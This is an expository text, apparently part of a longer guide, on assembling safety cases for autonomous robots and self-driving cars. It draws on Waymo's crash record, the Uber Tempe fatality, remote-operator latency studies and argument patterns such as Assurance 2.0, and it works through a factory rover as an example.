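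A single death can eliminate the saving. If one death has occurred, an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion miles to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. The conservative method needs 3.88 billion, even with 90% initial confidence that the car meets its goal. Under the worst prior in this case, a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, so a death strongly suggests that this car does not meet it.

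The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study programs that decide whether a car should intervene, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They show that logs that do not distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. If a log of the rover's guard lists "four failures", the guard might have stopped the rover unnecessarily four times or failed to protect four people. Classifying the failures later is difficult because a stop changes what happens next. If the rover brakes and nobody is hurt, someone still has to reconstruct whether it would otherwise have hit anyone.

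### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest public record of driverless operation comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
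|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from Waymo's crash counts (about 183, 80 and 3) and treat the human rates as exact. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the difference. The remaining doubt is whether the comparison is fair.

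The figures for human drivers come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, matched the human data to the types of vehicles and roads and the locations in which Waymo operated. The current comparison uses only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts usually have more crashes. For human drivers, Waymo counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and a fleet operator counts only its own.

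The largest adjustment raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, which a federal agency estimated at 32% of injury crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The conclusion does not depend on this adjustment, because Waymo does not apply it to airbag deployments or serious injuries, where the reductions are just as large or larger. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

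A good total could hide harm to one group, so the results for each group also matter. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The reduction was smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The record is very good evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries than people do. It is weaker evidence that they drive as well as a competent and careful driver, which is the British test, because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

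### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for the result to be statistically significant. At the American death rate of 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. One death would raise the bound to about 1.7. The national average is also a poor match for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

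There is indirect evidence about deaths. Serious injuries and deaths together are 95% lower, and many of the things that prevent serious injuries, such as lower speeds, also prevent deaths. In a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A safety case could use these results to support a prior, but not to replace a count of deaths, and it would also have to show that the simulator is credible for such crashes.

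### What outside researchers found

The most thorough outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, instead of raising the human rate. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes.

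On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The driverless cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

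Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. A car that often braked for nothing should be hit from behind more often than usual, so the lower rate is reassuring about false stops on city streets. The study left out freeways, so the question remains open there.

Another criticism is that many of the driverless cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found no passengers in 52% of the driverless cars that crashed. Among the more severe crashes it compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%. Empty seats therefore account for about 42% of the gap.

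Jang measures the share of crashes that injure someone, while Waymo measures injury crashes per mile, so that 42% should not be subtracted from Waymo's 82%. Crashes that set off airbags are also down by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. A stricter test is to divide Waymo's injury crashes by only the miles driven with a passenger. If half of the miles were empty, which is a guess, the rate would double to 1.34 per million miles and still be 64% below the human rate.

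The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which is a more awkward problem. Jang used a large language model to sort the descriptions and compared its answers with the coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the self-driving vehicle had struck the other one, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to how operators word their accounts. Teoh and colleagues read similar descriptions and may also have been influenced by the wording, though three people judged each case. Both studies also depend on the companies to report every crash, and IIHS had to use Waymo's own mileage figures because no federal rule requires operators to publish theirs.

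None of these criticisms is nearly strong enough to overturn the result. On the surface streets where they operated, Waymo's cars very probably caused far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers would have.

### The closed freeway lanes

In May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway trips after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). One passenger wrote on social media that the car had driven through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo issued a voluntary recall and updated the software to handle construction and emergency closures better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The cars returned to freeways around the end of July.

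On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Earlier that month, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars forming a blockade on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

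Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company also stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including the two in California. The ban and the wider pause were both in force in mid-November, while trips on surface streets continued. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

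The ban does not contradict the crash record. The 271-million-mile comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes, so it omits a car that drives past workers behind a barrier without hitting anyone.

Even if the comparison had included freeways, it could easily have hidden the problem. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and that the cars have 100 times as many injury crashes per mile there as human drivers have on average. Road workers would be in great danger, but those miles would add only about 0.04 to Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the overall reduction would slip from 82% to 81%.

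The relevant unit is the closure, so more incident-free miles on open roads would not answer the DMV either. By the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 representative closures without an incursion to claim that its cars enter at most 1 in 1,000. Repeated passes of the same closure with the same software are not independent, so three cars that enter it are closer to one failure than to three, and 3,000 successful passes of one well-marked closure would show very little. The company could stage many of the closures on a test track or in simulation, with cones and police cars in unusual places.

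The DMV was right to act before anyone was hurt, because the hazard it judged had returned after a repair meant to remove it. In a safety case, "the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets" and "the cars stay out of closed freeway lanes" are separate claims, and evidence for the first can't make up for a failure of the second. The rover's company would have the same problem if its record came from ordinary shifts and the rover then drove under scaffolding during the annual maintenance shutdown.

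### New software and new places

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, arguing that smaller groups would give less certain results and that recent miles dominate the total. About four-fifths of the 271 million miles do date from after the end of 2024. But the combined rate is an average across versions, so it may differ from the rate for the version a passenger is riding in. Waymo does not use the record to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and relies on a separate approval process and safety case for that.

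A company that counted only the hours run on its current software version would have far too few. If 100 rovers run day and night and get new software every four weeks, the fleet logs 67,200 hours on each version. Even with no injuries in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate would be about 45 per million hours, which is 45 times the target. The company has to count some hours from earlier versions or rely mainly on other evidence.

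The older hours count for more as evidence when the engineers are surer that the change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim in their earlier example, and then gets new software or moves to a new city.

| Confidence that the car is no less safe after the change | New miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
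| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred requires 19 million miles. With a doubt of one in five, the company needs more miles than the original car did. This looks absurd, but it happens because the engineers had 90% confidence in the original car's design and have claimed only that the changed car is probably no worse. If tests or proofs support a direct claim about the new version, the engineers should add it to the calculation.

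A very long record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one. As the old version accumulates clean miles, they rule out the possibility that both versions are bad, but not that the old one was excellent and the new one is not. That second possibility therefore makes up a growing share of the remaining doubt.

Old evidence can lose much of its value even when the new conditions look easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, imagine a car with unchanged software that has driven through the winter in one city and will now drive in summer, when difficult situations are rarer. If there is 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 incident-free winter encounters count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter data helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt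 about whether the seasons are comparable. The calculation does not yet cover software updates.

Zhao and colleagues think that trends such as a falling number of takeovers by test drivers are useful for planning but should not support safety decisions directly. Some companies might cite these trends to argue that their software improves with every release, so old miles make it look worse than it is. But an update that improves the average can still introduce a new fault, and drivers may take over less often because they have come to trust the car.

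Engineers can reuse more of the old evidence if they divide it up. If an update changes only the rover's navigation software, the old records still show how often the rover meets people, how well its brakes work on each floor and how often the guard's scanner breaks down. The engineers can also run recorded camera images through the new software to check that it detects everyone the old version detected. Replaying whole encounters is harder, because if the new version had turned left where the old one stopped, the fitter in the recording might have stepped somewhere else.

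## Evidence about the people who remain involved

The fitter in that recording is one of many people whose behaviour affects the rover's safety. A robot without a driver still has remote operators, supervisors during trials, maintenance staff, rescuers and bystanders. A traditional safety case can rely on common knowledge about trained operators at the controls. Much less is known about how well someone watches ten robots on a screen, so assumptions about the people around a robot need their own evidence. The table lists assumptions that seem reasonable for a safety case to make.

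| Person | Reasonable assumption | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Answers most requests correctly, but only after a delay | Response times and error rates from real shifts, including the busiest hours |
| Trial supervisor | Can stop the robot when watching, but does not always watch | Staged faults that the supervisor does not expect; records of where the supervisor looks |
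| Maintainer | Follows a written procedure for cutting off the power | Trials of the procedure on a faulty robot, by staff who did not write it |
| Rescuer | Has never seen this kind of robot | Exercises in which a fire crew has to find the off switch without help |
| Bystander | Behaves as people in that place usually do, which includes being careless | Observation of the site before and during trials |

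For maintenance, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* asks developers to show that people can safely reach or remove the robot even if all its systems have failed. It also recommends letting users and operators near a robot only after developers have demonstrated that it cannot harm them under any circumstances. Disconnecting and locking off the battery can bring a robot close to that standard during maintenance, but a rover that drives among people cannot come close because its target permits one injury per million hours.

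### The supervising driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself and had approached at 45 mph. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

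Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second at that point, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and its own might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

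The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The operator in the Uber crash had completed a three-week training programme, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a reward for her performance. This was evidence that she could intervene, but not that she would be watching. Uber could have checked whether she was watching, because cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In the few reviews they did, they found 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use in less than a year. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from each car.

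The rover's guard may fail in at most 2 of 1,000 demands. A supervisor who looks away 34% of the time and misses every danger that arises then would fail in about 340 of 1,000, or 170 times the limit. Many glances away are too short to cause a miss, but the gap is so large that allowing for them hardly helps.

NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rarer. The supervisor may therefore become less reliable as the robot improves, so engineers should not combine the failure rate of new software with a supervisor's failure rate measured on an older version.

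After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and stopped suppressing its own system's emergency braking. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures are sensible, but a safety case should also show that they work. Engineers could stage faults at unpredictable times during ordinary shifts on a closed site. To claim with 95% confidence that supervisors miss at most 1 fault in 100, they would need about 300 representative faults without a miss.

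### Whether a remote operator can act in time

Abeywickrama and colleagues report that participants in the Manchester workshop expected a safety case to show that operators can intervene when needed. To show this, the case has to establish that the operator can notice the request, connect to the robot, understand the scene and choose the right response, and that the command can reach the robot in time.

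How quickly a remote operator must respond depends on the job. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance, the robot keeps driving itself and the operator answers questions or suggests a route. A half-second delay is a serious problem in remote driving but may not matter in remote assistance if the robot is standing still.

*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay on a remotely driven car in Luxembourg. The median total delay, from camera to operator's screen plus from the operator's steering wheel to the car's, was 498 milliseconds on a 5G network and 516 on 4G. Data transmission took only about 25 milliseconds, while the camera and the steering mechanism took nearly 400, so a faster network would have made little difference. *Feasibility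 Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found a camera-to-screen delay of mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds on other equipment, compared with about 190 in Luxembourg.

The car in Luxembourg was parked, which probably made the connection more stable. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, streamed sensor data from a moving vehicle in Minneapolis and found that switching between cells could increase the delay by up to 85%. They think streaming one camera is feasible in most situations, but worry about the worst delays, because an emergency may happen during one of them. A safety case should therefore give the longest delays on the robot's actual routes as well as the median.

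There is no firm limit to compare these figures with. Fezeu and colleagues cite studies in which people could generally steer with an image delay below 100 milliseconds but found it nearly impossible above 500. Provost and colleagues quote the same two numbers from a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games. For remote assistance, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven American companies in 2026, found no research or federal standard establishing what delay is dangerous. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of between 80 and 300 milliseconds, and one reported a worst case of 500.

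People usually take much longer to react than the electronics. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies in which drivers took over from an automated car and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A remote operator may well be slower than these drivers, who were sitting in the car, because the operator must first connect and assess the scene. One expert interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) also thought that remote operation is profitable only if operators do other work while they wait.

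If *v* is the robot's speed, *t*₁ the electronic delay and *t*₂ the operator's takeover time, the robot travels

*d* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

before it begins to respond. The table uses a delay of 0.5 seconds and compares the rover at 1 m/s with a car at 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the speed at which the Uber car approached.

| Takeover time | Rover | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 s (fastest study) | 1.2 m | 24 m |
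| 2.72 s (average) | 3.2 m | 65 m |
| 19.79 s (slowest study) | 20 m | 408 m |

Braking adds about 25 cm to the rover's stopping distance on a dry floor and 22 metres to the car's, if the car brakes as hard as the Uber car could. With an average operator, the rover would need about 3.5 metres to stop, compared with 45 cm when it brakes by itself. The company should therefore not count on a remote operator to protect a fitter who steps out from behind a pipe, though it can count on one to help after the rover has stopped.

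### Attention and the number of robots

Better equipment can help operators stay aware of what their robots are doing. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored ground and air vehicles for hazards. Their situational awareness scores were better with vibrating alerts, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual alerts alone, and their workload did not increase. But participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, and an operator who has missed a hazard may still feel well informed. Response times and counts of missed hazards would be stronger evidence.

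Remote drivers also improve with practice. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving on the streets of Las Vegas, where a safety driver could still intervene, and found that remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. A safety case that uses results from experienced remote drivers therefore has to explain how the company will supervise new ones.

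The number of robots per operator also matters. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), operators helped automated vehicles through road works, handling one to four requests at a time. With four requests, vehicles waited longest and the differences between operators were largest. The interface design also affected waiting time. A company therefore cannot simply copy another company's ratio, and it should look at its slowest operators as well as the average.

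Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This may be enough on a normal day, but outsiders cannot check, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to say how often their operators intervene.

The evidence also needs to cover days when unusually many cars ask for help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but so many asked at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault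 in the cars' software. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free the cars in a particular order.

This is a common-cause failure, and the shared part is the control room. Suppose 300 cars ask for help at the same moment, 70 agents are on duty, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last 20 cars will wait two minutes before anyone looks at their requests. The rover's company should do the same calculation for a wireless failure that stops its whole fleet, which could leave a few rovers in front of fire exits.

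### Whether the robot should obey

An operator who responds in time can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The report does not explain why the agent answered incorrectly.

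All seven companies had assured Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. That protection is probably weakest when a vehicle requests guidance, because it does so when its software has low confidence and therefore little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, but this would add little if both agents saw the same blurred picture.

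The nuclear inspection robot modelled by Abeywickrama and colleagues goes further and ignores all operator commands once its safety wrapper has detected high radiation. This is sensible because the robot measures the radiation directly, while an operator in a hurry to finish may be looking only at a camera image. Blocking commands also makes the robot easier to verify, since engineers need not analyse what every possible command would do after high radiation is detected.

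The drawback is that the robot may be wrong. If its radiation sensor breaks and gives a false high reading, the robot stops for good, and someone may have to walk in to fetch it when an operator could have driven it out. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* therefore recommends keeping remote control in case the autonomous software fails. The remote link is then part of the system, so developers have to show that it is safe too. The white paper also suggests that monitors could enforce limits on speed and force even when a user tries to exceed them.

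These two recommendations are compatible because engineers can decide separately whether a robot should accept each command. The rover could accept a command to stop from anyone at any time, let an operator move it slowly out of the way, and reject every command to go faster than its guard allows. The nuclear robot could let an operator drive it slowly back the way it came. Accepting every stop command would be less suitable for a drone or a car on a fast road.

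Companies already limit remote movement in this way. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph, but have done so only in training. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph. With the delay and average takeover time used above, a car travels about 3 metres before it responds at 2 mph and about 14 metres at 10 mph, so the lower limit is much easier to defend in a safety case.

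### Misuse and people nobody can train

Foreseeable misuse is behaviour that the designers did not intend but could have expected. The workshop participants wanted evidence that developers had dealt with it, at least by operators. A rule supports a claim about behaviour only if someone checks that people follow it. Uber had a rule against using phones, but its own records showed that operators broke it.

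Passengers and bystanders may not know the rules at all. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's statement that a teenage passenger opened a door at 35 mph and tried to get out. According to the police, the passenger said the car had told him to get out in the middle of the street. A safety case has to cover both passengers who open doors too early and passengers who misunderstand an instruction.

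In the plant, someone might hang a coat over the rover's scanner, ride on the rover, or jump in front of it to see whether it stops. The engineers can identify many of these misuses by asking the staff what they would try and watching what they do in trials. Making a misuse harmless is usually better than forbidding it. For example, if the rover stops whenever something covers its scanner, safety does not depend on everyone having read a notice that forbids covering it.

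The Tempe crash shows that signs may do little to keep people out of a vehicle's path. Four signs on the central reservation prohibited pedestrians from crossing, but a brick pattern between them looked like a path. Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing where they should not, and their training covered this. Yet the software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks, and Uber changed the software. If the rover's safety case relies on people keeping to a marked walkway, the engineers should count how many actually do, especially at the end of a shift, when people are keen to leave.

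After a robot hits someone, a remote operator can still limit the harm. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still struck a schoolchild, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a specially trained Waymo team that responds to collisions. A company can test such a team in exercises, recording how long it takes to call for help and whether it finds out where the injured person is before it moves the car. The second check is essential because a robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

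## Assembling the argument and looking for its weak points

By now the rover's company might have test results, proofs, failure rates for the guard and records of how quickly its remote operators respond. To turn these into a safety case, the engineers have to combine them into a single argument, and the York guidance contains a pattern for this.

### From the top claim down to the components

The top claim in the July 2026 version of the pattern is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues place the separate claims about the robot inside and outside its operating domain below this one.

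To support the claim about the inside, engineers argue that they have controlled every hazardous scenario associated with the robot's operation. They do this by arguing that the robot's design satisfies the requirements in the safe operating concept.

The rest of the pattern repeats at each level of the design, from the whole robot to its subsystems and components. For each requirement, engineers provide evidence that the robot meets it, divide it into more detailed requirements for the next level, or do both. They also have to address hazardous failures that the design introduces. For example, a rover that relies on a laser scanner can fail if somebody smears grease on the scanner's window.

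Hawkins and colleagues leave the parts that any machine's safety case would need in white, and colour the parts that are new or that autonomy affects most. The coloured parts are the arguments that engineers have:

- described the operating domain well enough
- found the hazardous scenarios
- chosen a safe operating concept that controls them
- passed the requirements down correctly
- made suitable design decisions
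- managed the failures that the design introduces
- kept the robot safe outside its domain
- verified it with trustworthy evidence

Many of these arguments are about whether readers can trust a document, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. A safety case for a human-operated forklift usually doesn't need arguments of this kind.

The guidance covers only work done before deployment, although the top claim covers the robot's whole life. It also considers only one robot at a time, so a company with a fleet of rovers would have to add an argument about what happens when two of them meet in a narrow aisle.

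### The rover's argument

The table puts the rover's illustrative claims into this form.

| Part of the pattern | Claim for the rover | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The rover causes at most one injurious collision per million hours, and reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth | The claims below; the reasons for choosing this target |
| Outside the domain | The rover recognises an icy floor or failed lighting and stops where it blocks nobody | Trials at the edge of the domain |
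| Inside the domain | The engineers have found the hazardous scenarios and controlled each one | An analysis that site staff have reviewed; the claims below |
| Safe operating concept | The rover can stop before it reaches a person in its path | Braking tests; a proof about stopping distances |
| Navigation requirement | Navigation misses a person in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 representative encounters without a miss |
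| Guard requirement | When navigation misses someone, the guard fails at most 2 times in 1,000 | Component failure rates; regular checks; staged demands |
| Hazardous failures | Weaknesses that the guard shares with navigation do not push it over that limit | An analysis of common causes; separate hardware |

If the navigation system has 500 misses in a million hours and the guard fails in 2 of every 1,000 misses, there would be one injury, the most the target allows. The guard's limit of 2 in 1,000 therefore has to cover both its own faults and any weaknesses it shares with the navigation system. The engineers might allow 1 in 1,000 for each.

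That still leaves no room for injuries from false stops or from operation outside the domain. The calculation assumes that everyone both systems miss is injured. If the engineers could show that at most half these collisions injure anyone, because the rover is slow and padded, they would free half the target for the other injuries.

To find the claim on which most depends, the engineers can ask what would happen if each figure were really ten times worse.

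| Figure | Injuries per million hours if it is ten times worse | Would the engineers find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation misses 1 person in 10,000 | 10 | Almost certainly, from the 30,000 encounters |
| The guard's own faults defeat it 1 time in 1,000 | 5.5 | Almost certainly, from 3,000 staged demands |
| A shared weakness defeats the guard in 1 navigation miss in 1,000 | 5.5 | Probably not, because navigation misses someone only once every 2,000 hours |

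An error in the first figure would do the most harm, but a test of practical length would expose it. The case therefore depends most on the claim that the guard still works when navigation has missed someone. But if the rover passes its test, the engineers will have no misses to study, so they would have to use misses by earlier versions of the software or provoke new ones with steam, dim light and dark clothing.

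### Looking for reasons to doubt

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video of the rover driving straight at a kneeling fitter. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the claim and its support. If all 30,000 encounters took place on the day shift, the rover may still be safe at night, but the test provides little evidence of that. Doubts that a simulator is realistic, or that old mileage applies to new software, are also undercutting defeaters.

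Bloomfield and colleagues suggest another way to find doubts: build a counter-case for the opposite claim. The rover's engineers could try to argue that it will hit somebody during the annual maintenance shutdown. They would soon notice that the contractors have never encountered the rover, that scaffolding hides people from its sensors, and that it comes across twice as many people an hour. For each point, they can provide new evidence, change the rover, or narrow the claim to exclude that week and keep the rover in its charger. If a doubt remains, they should record it and explain why it is tolerable.

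It is best to look for weak points early. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that engineers write one level of the argument, then look for challenges to it before they write the next. His example is an insulin infusion pump, where the first level has three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. A reviewer who asks at that point whether there is a fourth hazard can still influence the design, whereas asking a year later will probably just add text to the safety case.

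Hawkins also wants engineers to separate the argument about risk from the argument about confidence. Everything in the risk argument must play a direct part in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. The relay that cuts the rover's power belongs there, but the qualifications of the technician who tested it belong in a confidence argument, which engineers attach at a marked link called an assurance claim point. A reader can then follow what stops the rover without reading training records. On the rover's diagram, the link between the 30,000 encounters and the navigation claim needs such a mark. The confidence argument there would show that the encounters were representative, that a separate record would have revealed any misses, and that nobody had tuned the software on those encounters.

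### Assurance 2.0

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets a stricter standard by requiring every step in the argument to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true. Engineers state any other condition the step needs as a "side-claim". For example, an argument that takes hazards one by one needs a side-claim that the engineers have found all the hazards and considered them in combination.

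For the rover, the step from the two failure rates to one injury per million hours needs at least two side-claims. One is that the rover meets no more than five people an hour, and another is that the guard's failure rate still applies after a navigation miss. The case depends most on the second claim, but in a looser argument the engineers might never write it down.

Bloomfield and Rushby examine whether a case's logic holds, what doubts, or "defeaters", people can find, what risks remain, and how probable the claims are. They want the result to be "indefeasible", meaning that the engineers have considered the credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that would change the decision. Known doubts may remain if somebody has examined them and decided that they do not matter. Engineers can stop looking for doubts once the case meets this standard.

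A robot's developers will find it hard to know when they have reached that point, because they cannot list doubts that nobody has had. If 1 in 500 of the rover's encounters is of a new type, the side-claim that the engineers have found every hazard is almost certainly false. They would have to replace it with a weaker one, for example that the rover slows down near anything it does not recognise. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly address conventional systems such as flight controls, and expect developers to understand almost completely how the system works. The rover's engineers could meet that expectation for the guard, but probably not for a learned component in the navigation software.

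### Whether to put a number on confidence

The rover's claims contain numbers, such as 1 miss in 10,000. Some researchers also want assessors to state how confident they are in each claim, and to calculate from this how confident they should be in the top-level claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give rules for this calculation. In one example, an assessor is 95% confident from tests that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident of the same thing from an automatic analysis of the program. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts:

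5% × 10% = 0.5%

so confidence rises to 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident that they are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%.

That last result is too low because it is below the 95% that the tests gave alone, and a second analysis that agrees with the tests should not reduce confidence. If the analysis merely repeated what the tests had shown, confidence would still be 95%, so the combined figure should be about 99% (0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%). Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim makes sense only when the argument fails if that claim is false, as it would if the list of hazards were badly incomplete.

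Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. One method they examined gave 89.996% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 99.9% sure the hazard list was complete, and still gave 86.404% when the assessor was only 0.01% sure. For the same two cases, Bloomfield and Rushby's new rules give 89.9% and 0.009%, though Bloomfield and Rushby would reject the second argument before calculating anything. They no longer recommend their earlier method for general use. It multiplied the confidence in every claim, so an argument with 20 claims at 95% each would have scored 36%, however good it was.

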